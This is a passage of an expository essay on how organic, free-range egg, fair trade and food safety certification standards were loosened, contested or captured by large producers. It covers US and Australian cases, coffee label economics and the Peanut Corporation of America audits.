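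In *Corporate Cooptation of Organic and Fair Trade Standards*, Jaffee and Howard (2010) examine how large companies have also helped to set and renegotiate the standards. They argue that the success of organic and fair trade food challenged large food companies and made both labels an inviting target. They also discuss regulatory capture, in which a body that should protect the public comes to serve the businesses it regulates.

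Morath argues that the National Organic Standards Board is now weighted towards people who work for large organic companies. The Act reserves seats for farmers, but the Secretary of Agriculture appoints every member and can choose which kind of farmer fills them. In April 2021, 43 current and former members warned the Secretary that weaker standards were undermining public confidence in organic food. That is a large number for a board of fifteen, although some may have objected because they had lost votes they cared about.

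Capture of the Board explains only some of the disputes. In 1997 the Board resisted the department's attempt to loosen the standard. In 2005 Congress made the decisive change, and the trade associations sided with the department. The 2017 vote on hydroponics is the clearest case of the Board favouring the less demanding option. Companies that wanted easier terms could turn to the Board, the department or Congress, and the Board could not block an act of Congress.

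Morath calls the result "quasi-greenwashing", meaning that a business obeys a rule but exploits shoppers' misunderstanding of it. Her examples are Driscoll's strawberries and Horizon milk, whose carton shows a smiling cow in a grassy field. More inspections would not help, because they would only confirm that the business was following the rule. She recommends bringing the rule closer to what shoppers expect, explaining it to them better, or both.

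Shoppers' expectations are harder to establish. Morath describes a 2019 study in which 49% of participants were slightly or not at all familiar with hydroponics. Most people in the control group neither agreed nor disagreed that hydroponic produce should qualify as organic, and it is not clear that people with no opinion have been deceived. The case for deception is stronger for milk, where the picture on the carton encourages a particular belief. Large companies did not create all the confusion, since many shoppers in the 1989 California survey already misunderstood the label.

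### The case for a common rule

Some defenders of large-scale organic farming argue that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Big producers and shops lower the price premium and bring organic food to people who could not previously buy it. The rule prohibits genetically engineered crops and most synthetic pesticides and fertilisers, even on industrial farms. Despite his criticism, Ikerd does not want to abandon the federal standard.

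The organic market has grown. The number of certified farms rose by 17% between 2016 and 2019 and another 5% by 2021, to 17,445. More than 15% of the fruit and vegetables sold in the United States are now organic. Demand for organic products passed $69 billion in 2023, according to The Regulatory Review's *Understanding the Meaning Behind USDA's Organic Label*.

The federal rule made it easier to sell organic food across state lines, but it accounts for only part of the growth in sales. Organic sales grew by about 25% a year between 1980 and 1989, when no federal standard existed. In the years after 1997 they grew by 15% to 21% a year, though from a much larger base.

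Defenders can also point out that the standard has not always loosened. The department abandoned the most controversial parts of the 1997 draft, and the pasture rule set requirements that some certified dairies had not previously faced. Both disputes were about things shoppers could easily picture, such as sewage sludge on a field or a cow that never grazes. The looser options prevailed on processing aids and nutrient solutions, which few shoppers think about. Four disputes are too few to prove that rules stay stricter on issues shoppers can picture, but such a pattern would not be surprising in a market for credence goods.

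### Stricter labels on top of the federal one

Soon after the hydroponics vote, two private groups introduced labels that farms can use alongside the federal seal. Organic farmers created one of the groups, the Real Organic Project, to distinguish their food from that of industrial organic operations. According to the trade magazine Food Quality & Safety, the project says that a tiny minority of "factory farms" produces a large and growing share of food labelled organic.

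The Regenerative Organic Alliance launched the second label, Regenerative Organic Certified. The alliance's members include the farming research organisation Rodale Institute and the clothing company Patagonia. The label covers soil health, pasture-based animal welfare, and fairness to farmers and workers. Farms must first meet the federal organic standard.

Some companies had already tried to distance themselves from the federal label. Jaffee and Howard cite a 2006 press release in which Eden Foods explained why it chose not to use the department's seal.

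The add-on labels restore a choice that the uniform rule took away. A certifier that prefers soil-grown crops can't refuse federal certification to a farm for being hydroponic, but a separate organisation can refuse the farm its own label. If enough shoppers recognise that label and pay more for it, the berry grower in the earlier example can afford to keep building up her soil.

Like earlier private certification, the new labels require farmers to go through another inspection. Shoppers also have to learn what another symbol means, which was the Soil Association's difficulty in Britain. Gwendolyn Wyard of the Organic Trade Association warned that shoppers could tire of labels and wrongly conclude that the federal standard ignored soil and animal welfare. She wanted add-on labels to support the federal seal, not compete with it.

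Wyard nevertheless traced the new labels to the department's retreat from developing organic standards. The department had withdrawn a finished rule on animal welfare, including hens' outdoor access, in March 2018, and it did not propose a replacement until 2022. Private groups were taking up work that the industry had asked the federal government in 1990 to do.

In October 2025, The Regulatory Review still described legislation, further action by the Department of Agriculture and add-on labels as proposed remedies. Hydroponic growers could still use the organic seal, a right the courts had upheld in 2022, so shoppers who wanted berries grown in soil had to look for a second label or ask the farmer.

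## What "free-range" and "outdoor access" came to mean for eggs, 1995 to 2026

Australian egg rules limit the number of hens per hectare of outdoor range, which makes the change in the standard measurable. The basic limit for free-range hens was 1,500 in 2002, and the legal standard that took effect in 2018 allows 10,000. The American organic rule required outdoor access only in general terms, so the dispute there was over whether a roofed porch counted as outdoors.

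### From 1,500 hens to 20,000

The limit of 1,500 hens per hectare, or 6.7 square metres of range per hen, comes from a welfare code that Australian and New Zealand farm ministers endorsed in 2002. Most Australian states left compliance voluntary. The code allowed more hens if farmers regularly moved them onto fresh ground with some growing fodder. Large producers concluded that farms that rotated their flocks had no upper limit. Small farmers and welfare groups took 1,500 as the maximum, and the consumer group CHOICE argued in *Free range eggs* (2015) that the rotation clause applied only to meat chickens. Agriculture departments supported the large producers' reading, according to Consumer Affairs Australia New Zealand's *Free Range Egg Labelling* (2016), the official study of options for a legal definition.

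Under the looser reading, a flock of 30,000 hens needed only 3 hectares of range, at 10,000 hens per hectare, instead of 20 hectares at 1,500 per hectare. Demand was also growing. The free-range share of the Australian grocery egg market rose from about 25% in 2010 to about 40% in 2014.

In 2010 the Australian Egg Corporation, the industry's marketing and research body, applied for a certification trade mark that would have allowed 20,000 free-range hens per hectare (two per square metre), more than thirteen times the code's basic figure. By CHOICE's account, the corporation acknowledged that nearly a third of free-range production exceeded that density, so the mark's limit would have been stricter than existing practice on those farms.

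The mark needed approval from the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces consumer law. In November 2012 the ACCC proposed to refuse approval because the rules might mislead shoppers. The densities were far higher than in existing standards, very few hens went onto the range at any one time, and farms routinely trimmed the birds' beaks. Only seven of about 1,600 submissions supported the 20,000 limit, according to The Poultry Site's *ACCC Rejects Egg Corporation's Definition of 'Free Range'* (2012). The corporation withdrew its application in December.

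Farms could still keep hens at that density, but without a national seal for it. In 2013 Queensland raised its legal limit from 1,500 to 10,000 for farms that met extra welfare conditions. The supermarket chain Coles also set a limit of 10,000 for its own-brand eggs.

| Year | Standard or practice | Hens per hectare | Range per hen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | National welfare code, without rotation | 1,500 | 6.7 m² |
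| 2012 | Industry's proposed mark, later withdrawn | 20,000 | 0.5 m² |
| 2013 | Queensland law, with extra welfare conditions | 10,000 | 1 m² |
| 2015 | Largest brands, by their own declaration | 10,000 | 1 m² |
| 2018 | National legal standard | 10,000 | 1 m² |

### What the words were worth

CHOICE compared egg prices in 93 Australian supermarkets. For a dozen 50-gram eggs, its average prices come to A$3.30 for caged, A$4.26 for barn-laid and A$5.94 for free-range. It could establish the outdoor stocking density for 35 of 55 free-range products. The 14 with 1,500 hens per hectare or fewer averaged A$7.14 a dozen, and the 21 with more averaged A$5.88.

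The premium over caged eggs was therefore about two-thirds as large for eggs from the more crowded farms as for eggs from the roomier ones. Most of the premium seems to have come from the words "free range", regardless of stocking density. The comparison is rough, since small brands may charge more for other reasons, and CHOICE found no consistent link between price and density. But a farmer at Kangaroo Island Free Range told CHOICE that larger rivals were pushing some farms with 1,500 hens per hectare out of the market.

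Few shoppers complained, as one would expect with a credence good. The ACCC received 88 contacts about false free-range claims in three and a half years. State and territory regulators recorded only three complaints about egg labels in the two financial years to June 2015. One of the three was about rotten eggs that also turned out not to be free-range.

### The courts' definition

Australian consumer law bans misleading claims, and the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) first used it against plain fraud. C.I. & Co in 2011 and Rosie's Free Range Eggs in 2012 were each penalised A$50,000 for selling cage eggs as free-range.

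Later cases concerned farms whose hens did have an outdoor range. In 2014 the Federal Court ruled against Pirovic Enterprises because its hens did not move about freely outdoors on most ordinary days. The court pointed to crowded barns, large flocks, and the number, size and placement of the openings to the range. It ordered Pirovic to pay A$300,000. The company behind Darling Downs Fresh Eggs had to pay A$250,000 for similar claims. Another producer, Snowdale Holdings, argued that its hens could go outside but chose not to.

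The court's test depended on what the hens actually did, which a density figure does not measure. Even a large range can have few hens on it if the doors are small and far from where the birds live. The court also used the ordinary meaning of "free range", so a farm that met an industry scheme's definition could still lose. Producers could not avoid this test by switching to a more lenient certifier, nor could a trade association loosen it by rewriting a standard.

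### How the limit became 10,000

In October 2015 the government consulted on a legal definition that used the court's test, which required most hens to go outdoors on most ordinary days. Egg Farmers of Australia, a federation of producers' groups, replied that larger producers supplied 80% of the market and were unsure whether they would pass. Other producers said that "most hens" was hard to measure and that farmers might have to force birds outside. Humane Society International found the test inadequate because it did not cover stocking density or wider welfare conditions. Officials dropped the test after the consultation.

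The Australian Government's *Australian Consumer Law (Free Range Egg Labelling) Information Standard 2017* requires "meaningful and regular access" to an outdoor range where hens can roam and forage. It allows up to 10,000 hens per hectare and makes producers display the density prominently on the carton. Farmers may keep hens in for reasons such as bad weather, predators or medical treatment, as long as the total time is not unreasonable. According to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Free Range Egg Labelling*, ministers also agreed to protect compliant producers from claims of misleading conduct, so the courts' test would no longer apply to those producers' use of "free range".

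Consumer Affairs Australia New Zealand estimated that the new standard would cost businesses A$4.9 million at the start and then save them A$0.7 million a year, mainly because they would spend less time following court rulings and checking their own compliance. The initial cost covered only reading the rules and changing labels, not land, fences or smaller flocks, because officials expected that most free-range producers already met the limit. They had found no clear evidence of widespread harm to shoppers, so they ruled out any regulation with significant compliance costs.

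The amount of harm depended on what shoppers thought they were buying, and surveys disagreed about that. When CHOICE asked people to choose a suitable number of hens per hectare, 41% did not know and only 2% chose 10,000. A survey for the New South Wales farmers' association used diagrams instead, and 72% of free-range buyers said that one hen per square metre, the same density, met or exceeded their expectations. Few people can picture a hectare, which is a reason to put more weight on the survey with diagrams. It also makes the per-hectare figure now printed on cartons less useful.

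Officials considered a separate name, "open range", for farms with no more than 1,500 hens per hectare. Small-farm groups had mixed views on the name and doubted that shoppers would understand it. Both large and small producers wanted to keep "free range", the label shoppers already paid extra for.

### Porches on American organic farms

Some large American producers of organic eggs attached porches with roofs and screened sides to their henhouses and counted them as outdoor space. In a press release, Common Dreams' *Fighting Among Corporate Organic Factions Places Organic Animal Welfare in Limbo* (2017), campaigners complained that the Department of Agriculture (USDA) accepted small porches. Certifiers who disagreed could not impose a stricter standard, but practices still varied. In a fact sheet quoted in Good Morning America's *Trump USDA withdraws animal welfare regulation for organic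 farms*, the USDA blamed unclear standards for the inconsistency among producers.

On 19 January 2017, the last full day of the Obama administration, the US Department of Agriculture published a rule that would have required minimum amounts of space, light and outdoor access, and would have stopped producers from counting porches as outdoor space. Producers who relied on porches would have had to make expensive changes to their buildings. The Trump administration delayed the rule and withdrew it in March 2018.

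The department's main reason was legal. The 1990 Act authorises further standards "for the care" of organic livestock, and the department now took "care" to mean health care, such as limits on antibiotics and parasite treatments. On that reading, Congress had not authorised general animal welfare rules about outdoor space, transport or slaughter. The department also argued that the rule's burdens outweighed its benefits and that detailed requirements could discourage new farming methods. It nevertheless kept its older, vaguer requirement for outdoor access.

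An article from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, supported the withdrawal and argued that the government should stop defining "organic" altogether. It accused the rule's supporters of rent-seeking, or using regulation to gain an advantage over competitors, since many of them already met most of the requirements and their rivals did not. It proposed kosher food as a model, because private agencies offer stricter and more basic standards and buyers choose between them. But that system relies on observant customers who check labels, and egg buyers have not been as careful.

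Supporters of the rule said that the Act does not require a cost-benefit test, and that inconsistent outdoor access deceives shoppers, which is the market failure the Act exists to prevent. USDA (2018) summarised their comments when it withdrew the rule. Some also claimed that the rule imposed no costs, because organic certification is voluntary, but a producer who had built henhouses around porches that the department accepted would have had to pay for rebuilding or give up the organic premium.

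### The 2023 rule

USDA issued a new rule on organic livestock and poultry in November 2023. Organic poultry must have year-round outdoor access except in limited situations, and porches do not count as outdoor space, according to USDA's *Organic Livestock and Poultry Standards (OLPS) Final Rule*. Oregon Tilth's *USDA Publishes New Standards for Organic Livestock and Poultry Production* adds that at least 75% of the outdoor area must be soil. The Organic Trade Association welcomed the rule as making competition among producers fairer.

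The National Chicken Council, an industry group, warned in *USDA Publishes New Standards for Organic Livestock and Poultry Production* (2023) that year-round outdoor access could lead to more cases of avian influenza. Disease is a better argument for porches than cost, since a screened porch gives hens some fresh air while keeping them away from most wild birds. But a porch still isn't what shoppers imagine when they read about outdoor access.

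The rule took effect in January 2024, and most of its requirements became binding a year later. But USDA gave farms that were already certified organic by January 2025 until January 2029 to meet the requirements on outdoor density, soil and vegetation, and exits from the henhouse. A farm certified in the first week of 2025 could face the full outdoor requirements four years before a competitor certified a week earlier. The delay gives existing farms time to rebuild and also shields them from the cost that new entrants must bear.

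The farms may never have to comply. As of June 2026, the department was reviewing the rule under an executive order against regulations that place "undue burdens" on businesses and had not decided whether to change it, according to Agri-Pulse's *Organic sector pushes USDA to keep animal welfare rule intact*. If the department again reads "care" as health care, it could use the 2018 legal argument against the new rule.

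### Setting a floor that large producers already meet

Australia set its mandatory minimum standard at a stocking density the largest producers had already declared, and the standard was still in force in October 2025. In the United States, many existing egg farms could not meet the minimum standard, and nine years after its first version they still had time before the outdoor requirements applied to them. The biggest suppliers have little reason to fight a rule that requires little of them, but two cases cannot prove that large producers decide which standards survive, and the change of administration in 2017 clearly mattered.

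The Australian compromise has a reasonable defence. It made densities above 10,000 hens per hectare illegal for eggs sold as free-range, with penalties of up to A$1.1 million for companies. It also made farms publish their stocking density, which many had kept off the carton, so a careful shopper can look for eggs from a farm with 750 hens per hectare. Michael McCormack (2017), the minister who signed the standard, called it a "sensible balance". A limit of 1,500 would have forced most large brands to find more land, reduce their flocks or drop the words "free range", and the price of free-range eggs would probably have risen.

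Animal welfare groups objected that the limit was more than six times the old voluntary figure, as HuffPost Australia's *This Is What the Government's New Free Range Egg Guidelines* reported. European Union law generally allows 2,500 hens per hectare. The higher Australian limit makes compliance easier without improving conditions for the hens, and it gives legal approval to practices that spread while the code was voluntary and its meaning disputed. The standard expires after ten years, so the government will have to decide around 2027 whether to renew it, and could change the limit then.

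Farmers who do more than the minimum need another way to tell shoppers so, and some in the United States use "pasture-raised". In *Pastured Poultry Producers Urge FDA to Align "Pasture-Raised" Egg Labeling* (2026), the American Pastured Poultry Producers Association complained that producers were putting this term on eggs from free-range systems, which must provide outdoor access but not vegetation. The Department of Agriculture defines "pasture-raised" for poultry meat, but the Food and Drug Administration oversees eggs in their shells and does not apply that definition. The association asked the FDA to adopt it for egg cartons. Its members would gain from a stricter rule, as the farms that supported the 2017 organic rule would have.

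## Fair trade and its rival coffee labels, 1988 to 2026

Organic and free-range labels describe how a farm works. A fair trade label also sets a minimum price for buyers, because its main purpose is to raise the incomes of poor farmers. Much of the cost therefore falls on the company that buys the coffee, which can switch to a label with weaker requirements if it finds the price too high.

### A price in the rules

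A faith-based organisation created the first modern fair trade label in the Netherlands in 1988 and named it Max Havelaar, after a fictional Dutchman who opposed the exploitation of coffee pickers in the Dutch colonies. Groups in other countries copied the idea, and in 1997 they formed the umbrella body now called Fairtrade International. *The Economics of Fair Trade* (Dragusanu, Giovannucci and Nunn, 2014) reports that fair trade coffee sales grew from 12,000 tonnes in 2000 to 123,200 tonnes in 2010. Even so, the label covered only 1.8% of world coffee exports in 2009.

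Buyers of fair trade coffee pay the market price or a fixed minimum, whichever is higher, plus a premium that the farmers' cooperative votes to spend on things like schools or better equipment. In Central America the minimum was $1.21 a pound until June 2008, and the premium was 5¢ until June 2007 and 10¢ after that. At the earlier rates, a buyer owed $1.26 when the market price was 61¢, and $1.45 when it was $1.40. Buyers also agree to contracts of at least a year and to advance up to 60% of the payment if the cooperative asks.

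Inflation weakened the minimum price. Fairtrade International raised it to $1.25 in 2008 and $1.40 in 2011, but according to calculations in *Who's the Fairest of Them All?* (Jaffee and Howard, 2016), it would have had to reach $2.70 by 2014 to be worth as much to farmers as in 1988. This was an unusual kind of drift in the rules, because raising the price too slowly was enough to weaken the standard.

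### More certified coffee than buyers

A cooperative that passes inspection may sell its whole crop as fair trade, but nobody has to buy it on those terms. *Fair Trade and Free Entry* (de Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet, 2015) cites an estimate that eligible small farmers could grow about seven times as much coffee as the fair trade market bought. The rules set no limit on the number of cooperatives, and local certifiers had a reason to keep approving more because they earned a fee for each certification.

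In most markets, new sellers push the price down. Here the rules hold the price up, so new sellers instead reduce the share of its crop that each cooperative can sell as fair trade. Let *s* be that share, *r* the premium, *f* the minimum price, *p* the market price and *k* the cost of certification, with all money amounts per pound. Because the cooperative pays to certify its whole crop, its gain per certified pound is

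*s*(*r* + max(0, *f* − *p*)) − *k*.

The middle term is the gap between the minimum and the market price, or zero if the market price is higher. Cooperatives keep joining, which lowers *s*, until the expected gain reaches zero. If the premium is 10¢, certification costs 3¢ and the market price stays above the minimum, they stop joining when *s* falls to 30%.

The three economists tested this model on the records of a large Central American association that bought coffee from about 100 cooperatives a year between 1997 and 2009 and had the right to sell all of it as fair trade. The association sometimes split one delivery between fair trade and ordinary buyers. This let the economists compare prices for the same coffee, so the comparison would not be skewed if fair trade buyers generally got better beans.

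Between 2001 and 2003, when world coffee prices collapsed, the fair trade price was about 60¢ a pound above a market price of 61¢. The association found fair trade buyers for only about a sixth of its certified coffee, so the gain averaged 10.4¢ a pound across all of it. It did not sell more than 28% as fair trade in any year.

Over the whole period the label added an average of 4.4¢ a pound, or 2.5¢ after certification costs, which cooperatives have paid since 2004. Between 2005 and 2009, when market prices were generally above the minimum, the cooperatives lost 1.2¢ a pound. For a typical coffee-growing household in Guatemala, a gain of 2.5¢ a pound was worth $20 to $50 a year, depending on how much the cooperative passed on.

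Cooperatives may accept losses on certification in good years as insurance against another collapse in prices. But in a 2011 census of Guatemalan coffee cooperatives, 11% of those with certification had cancelled it since 2006, and all of them gave the cost as their main reason.

The evidence for oversupply is strong, but the evidence that entry eliminated the whole gain is weaker. When the market price was above the minimum, the association sold an estimated 31.6% of its coffee as fair trade. De Janvry and colleagues present this as almost exactly what their model predicts, but that prediction uses the 10¢ premium. For the 5¢ premium that applied until June 2007, the formula gives 60%. The association may also have sold a smaller share as fair trade than other sellers did, since Fairtrade International reported that certified coffee producers sold 45% of their coffee on fair trade terms.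 At that share, a 10¢ premium would leave a gain of 1.5¢ a pound after certification costs, even in years when the minimum price made no difference.

All of this could happen without anyone breaking a rule. The association's contract prices closely followed the fair trade formula, and the economists found little evidence of improper certification. In the compliance condition, free entry had reduced *V*, the future profit a producer expects from the label, while shoppers kept paying extra.

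### What farmers gained

Nathan Nunn, an economist then at Harvard, and his co-authors take a more favourable view of similar evidence. In one study they review, Nicaraguan farmers received 84¢ a pound for coffee sold as fair trade during the price collapse, while farmers selling ordinary coffee to a cooperative received 41¢. Fair trade and organic farmers could not sell their whole crop under a label, so they averaged 56¢, compared with 40¢ for conventional farmers. A study of 360 farmers in Peru found no statistically significant difference in price.

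Such comparisons can mislead if better farmers are more likely to join. Dragusanu and Nunn reduced this problem in a 2013 paper by following 262 Costa Rican coffee mills from 1999 to 2010 and seeing what changed when mills became certified. Certified mills earned 5¢ more per exported pound and sold about the same quantity as the others. That gain is close to the 4.4¢ in the Central American records, so the two groups of economists disagree more about what the gain means than about its size.

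Dragusanu and colleagues argue that new entrants also spread the label's other benefits. Farms that join have to follow the rules on chemicals and working conditions even if they earn nothing extra. In one Nicaraguan survey, 43% of fair trade farmers had adopted soil and water conservation practices, compared with 10% of conventional farmers. In the same region, 77% of fair trade farmers said their cooperative offered credit before the harvest, compared with 33% of the others.

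This is a good defence of an environmental label, but it helps fair trade less, because shoppers pay extra mainly to raise farmers' incomes. Of 180 certified farmers in Peru, 77% felt they had gained nothing from the premium. In studies from several countries, cooperative members also complained that their leaders did not explain how they spent the money.

Limiting entry would protect the gain for farmers already in the scheme but exclude equally poor farmers outside it. Finding more buyers would help both groups.

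### Starbucks and the departure of Fair Trade USA

TransFair USA, then the only fair trade licensing body in the United States, looked for those buyers. At first a company had to buy at least 5% of its coffee on fair trade terms to use the label. TransFair had dropped this rule by 2000, when Starbucks joined with less than 1% of its coffee. Small roasters that sold only fair trade coffee complained that Starbucks could improve its image far more cheaply than they could.

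TransFair had no American rival under the fair trade name until 2006, so it did not loosen the rule to keep up with a laxer fair trade label. But large companies could choose other sustainability labels. The Rainforest Alliance had certified coffee farms since 1995, and Utz, which merged with it in 2018, also competed for the companies' business. Both put less emphasis than fair trade on raising farmers' incomes. TransFair could offer farmers more sales only if big buyers accepted its terms.

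In 2011 TransFair renamed itself Fair Trade USA and announced that it would leave the international system, which it did in 2012. It wanted to certify coffee from plantations that use hired workers. Fairtrade International already allowed this for tea, bananas and flowers, but it certified coffee, cocoa and several other crops only from small farmers. Paul Rice, Fair Trade USA's chief executive, called plantation workers "the poorest of the poor" and said the rule denied them the benefits of fair trade.

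Small farmers already could not sell most of their harvests at fair trade prices, and they feared that large companies would move their existing purchases to plantations. Their objection was partly self-interested, because their share of the market would fall further, but it also followed directly from the oversupply.

The break changed what Fair Trade USA certifies. Its income from licensing fresh produce, much of it from large farms, grew by 36% from 2019 to 2020 and by nearly 20% the next year, according to *Looking Back, Looking Forward* (Canning, 2022), a report for the campaign group Fair World Project. In 2016 it certified Driscoll's, the berry company involved in the organic disputes, after a boycott by farmworkers' supporters. Canning argues that certifications like this one protect a company's reputation more than its workers.

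### When two labels do less good than one

Campaigners and industry have also competed over labels for wood. Environmental groups set up the Forest Stewardship Council in 1993, and the American timber industry launched a more flexible label a year later. *Competing Environmental Labels* (Fischer and Lyon, 2014) uses this case to introduce a model of what happens when an industry label starts competing with a strict one.

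In the model, an environmental group and a trade association each write one standard. The group wants the greatest total environmental improvement, and the association wants the greatest total profit for its industry. Firms differ in how much each unit of improvement costs them. Each firm picks its most profitable option, which may be either label or none. Shoppers know exactly what both labels require and pay more for the stricter one, but each further improvement adds less to the price.

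A stricter standard makes each firm that stays improve more, but it drives out the firms that can barely afford it. The group raises its standard until the two effects balance. The association sets a lower standard because it also counts the cost to its members. When both labels exist, the association usually sets a lower standard than it would alone, since the firms that can improve most cheaply have gone to the group's label.

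Fischer and Lyon first work out a case in which firms' costs are spread evenly over a range. The group sets its standard at 9 units of improvement and, without a rival, attracts 15.6% of firms. When the association adds a label at about 1.5 units, the group's share drops to 8.4%, while the new label attracts 42.3% of firms. Average improvement across the industry stays at 1.4 units per firm, because the small gains from many new participants cancel the losses from firms that switched to the weaker label.

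The second label can do harm if many firms have similar costs. For example, using invented numbers, a strict coffee label requires 10 units of improvement and earns a farm 30¢ a pound, while a lax label requires 4 units and earns 20¢. Both standards stay fixed, and every farm produces the same amount.

| Cost per unit of improvement | Profit with strict label | Profit with lax label | Choice if both exist |
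|---|---|---|---|
| 1¢ | 20¢ | 16¢ | strict |
| 2¢ | 10¢ | 12¢ | lax |
| 4¢ | −10¢ | 4¢ | lax |

Suppose 10 farms have a cost of 1¢, 60 a cost of 2¢ and 30 a cost of 4¢. With only the strict label, 70 farms join and produce 700 units of improvement. After the lax label arrives, the 60 middle farms switch to it and the 30 high-cost farms join it. The total falls to 460 units, even though every farm now has a label and the farms' combined profits have risen by 30%.

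If instead only 10 farms have a cost of 2¢ and 80 have a cost of 4¢, the strict label alone produces 200 units and the two labels together produce 460. Each farm that moves down from the strict label lowers the total by 6 units, and each farm that newly joins raises it by 4, so the result depends on how many farms are in each group.

Fischer and Lyon found a similar pattern when they simulated other cost distributions and let both organisations adjust their standards. Competition tended to do harm when firms' costs were close together. In some cases the environmental group loosened its standard to win firms back, and the total improvement was then always lower than with its label alone. They suggest that a second label may help in the early years, when few firms can meet a strict standard, and do harm later, when most can.

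The model understates the harm a lax label can do, because it assumes that shoppers understand the difference between the labels. In a 2013 survey that Jaffee and Howard cite, most Americans saw no difference between the full fair trade seal and a nearly identical one for products with a single fair trade ingredient. If shoppers in the coffee example paid 30¢ for either label, even the farms with the lowest costs would choose the lax one, and total improvement would fall to 400.

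Real coffee farms also have less choice than the model's firms. In 2011, 80% of fair trade producer organisations held at least one other certification, most often organic, and many had fair trade coffee that they could not sell as such. A laxer label harmed fair trade when roasters used it for purchases they would otherwise have made on fair trade terms, but not when they used it to buy this surplus.

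### Did the standards fall?

Economic theory does not settle whether competition between labels lowers their standards. *Social Labeling by Competing NGOs* models campaign groups that sell labelling services. In the model, competition raises standards when the number of groups is fixed, but standards are lower when new groups can enter. Heyes and Martin (2018), in *Inefficient NGO labels*, add that an established group may narrow the scope of its label to keep rivals out.

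In American fair trade, the new labels were mostly stricter than the one they competed with. A Swiss organic certifier introduced Fair for Life in 2006. Fairtrade International brought its own label to the United States in 2012 to replace the one it had lost, and an association of Latin American farmers' groups launched the Small Producers' Symbol the same year. Jaffee and Howard compared the written standards of all four labels as of about 2014.

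| Label | Minimum coffee price | Coffee from plantations | Least fair trade content for a seal on mixed products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Trade USA | Fairtrade International's | allowed | 20% |
| Fairtrade America | Fairtrade International's | not allowed | 20% |
| Fair for Life | none, but must cover production costs | allowed | 80% |
| Small Producers' Symbol | above Fairtrade International's | not allowed | 50% |

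They conclude that the newer labels raised standards, whereas in the usual account an industry label undercuts one run by campaigners. The table supports this only in part. Fairtrade America largely kept the rules that had applied before the split. Fair for Life has no fixed minimum price and certifies plantations, but it is the only one of the four that inspects labour practices at the companies selling the finished product. Only the Small Producers' Symbol is clearly stricter on price.

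Some rules also became tougher. Fair for Life strengthened its labour rules in 2013, and in 2014 Fairtrade International strengthened hired workers' right to organise and began to require progress towards a living wage. These changes are hard to reconcile with a simple race to the bottom. But trade unions and others contributed to them, so competition between labels may not have caused them. The comparison also leaves out Utz and the Rainforest Alliance, the alternatives that mattered most to large coffee companies.

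The strictest labels remained small. The Small Producers' Symbol had sixty producer groups and nine licensed companies, while Fair Trade USA kept Starbucks, Dole and Green Mountain Coffee. Jaffee and Howard write that the stricter a label is, the smaller it tends to be. Shoppers who wanted a stricter label could now find one if they knew what to look for, but most fair trade sales did not depend on such shoppers.

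These differences arise partly from who controls the rules. Farmers' organisations own the Small Producers' Symbol and hold half the seats in Fairtrade International's general assembly. They have no seats in the governance of Fair Trade USA, which was the most willing to accept what large buyers wanted. Farmers also have their own commercial interests, since a ban on plantation coffee both protects the character of the label and keeps out their cheapest competitors.

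### Companies that write their own standards

A company can also leave outside labels altogether. Starbucks, the food company Mondelez and the British supermarket Sainsbury's have developed in-house schemes, and Canning says other brands have moved to certifications with weaker requirements, especially on price. A company with its own scheme both sets the standard and buys the crop, so it can decide how much keeping its promise will cost. It may still hire outside inspectors, but they can only check farms against the rules the company has chosen.

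The threat to leave makes it hard for a label to raise its price. Fairtrade International raised its minimum price for cocoa in 2018. According to Canning, the volume sold on fair trade terms then fell, and the share of certified farmers' cocoa that found a fair trade buyer went from 33% in 2018 to just under 29% in 2020. Two years of figures are too few to separate the effect of the price from changes in harvests or demand, but the free-entry model does predict a decline when a higher price attracts farmers and puts off buyers.

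American law does little to stop a company from using the language of fair trade after it drops the standard. Starobin, Agyekumhene and Scott, in *Are Fair Labor Labels Trustworthy?* (2025), explain that the exact names "Fairtrade" and "Fair Trade USA" are trademarks, but a company may call its coffee "fairly traded" without following any government or outside standard. The general ban on misleading claims still applies, but it is hard to enforce because no federal agency has defined what the claim means, as was the case for organic food before 1990.

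Some farmworkers' organisations have tried to get stronger commitments from buyers. In the Fair Food Program, which a group of Florida farmworkers founded in 2011, large buyers such as Walmart sign agreements to stop buying from any farm that the programme suspends. Inspectors interview at least half of a farm's workers, who can also report problems to a hotline at any hour. A suspended farm loses major customers as well as a seal, so *V* is large, and the interviews and hotline raise *q*, the chance of getting caught.

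Starobin and colleagues note that shoppers in much of the United States still cannot find food from the programme's farms. Strict labels without committed buyers have done worse. The Agricultural Justice Project, founded because the federal organic rule left out farmworkers, asked farms to pay living wages and buyers to pay fair prices. It suspended its certification programme in 2025, partly because it lacked money.

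## Food safety audits and the question of who pays the auditor, 2008 to 2019

Unlike the strictest fair trade labels, which struggled to find committed buyers, food safety audits have many, because food manufacturers, shops and restaurants typically require their suppliers to get a certificate from a private auditor. The supplier pays for the certificate. Lytton and McAllister (2014) point out in *Oversight in Private Food Safety Auditing* that suppliers want the cheapest certificate they can get, so an auditor who wants their business has a reason to be less rigorous. A supplier without a certificate may lose its main customers, so *V* in the compliance condition is large. This should encourage good hygiene, but it also makes a lenient auditor more valuable to the supplier.

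### Peanut Corporation of America

Peanut Corporation of America, which supplied peanut paste to Kellogg and other food companies, hired AIB International to audit its plants. Supermarket News reported that AIB rated the plants in Blakely, Georgia, and Plainview, Texas, "superior" in 2008. That autumn health officials began to report salmonella infections, which investigators traced to the company's products. By the time of a congressional hearing on 19 March 2009, at least 691 people had fallen ill, according to CIDRAP's *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009). The television station 6abc reported at least nine deaths.

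Kellogg's chief executive testified that his company had relied on AIB's favourable audits of the Georgia plant in 2007 and 2008. In a statement quoted by Perishable Pundit, a Kellogg spokeswoman said the company had expected AIB to look at the plant's own salmonella tests but did not yet know whether it had. Peanut Corporation had also sent Kellogg written results showing no salmonella in its paste. According to Food Engineering's *There's plenty of blame to go around*, e-mails the congressional committee released showed that Peanut Corporation's president knew of problems and did not tell customers about earlier positive tests.

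Nestlé had sent its own inspectors to the same two plants. In 2002 they found the Georgia plant "filthy", according to Representative Henry Waxman's summary of their report, and in 2006 they found major pest control problems in Texas, Restaurant Business reported. Nestlé rejected the company as a supplier both times. Its inspectors worked for a firm that would have used the peanuts in its own products, while AIB worked for the seller. The comparison is inexact because Nestlé's visits came one to six years before the AIB audits that Kellogg relied on, and the plants may have changed in between.

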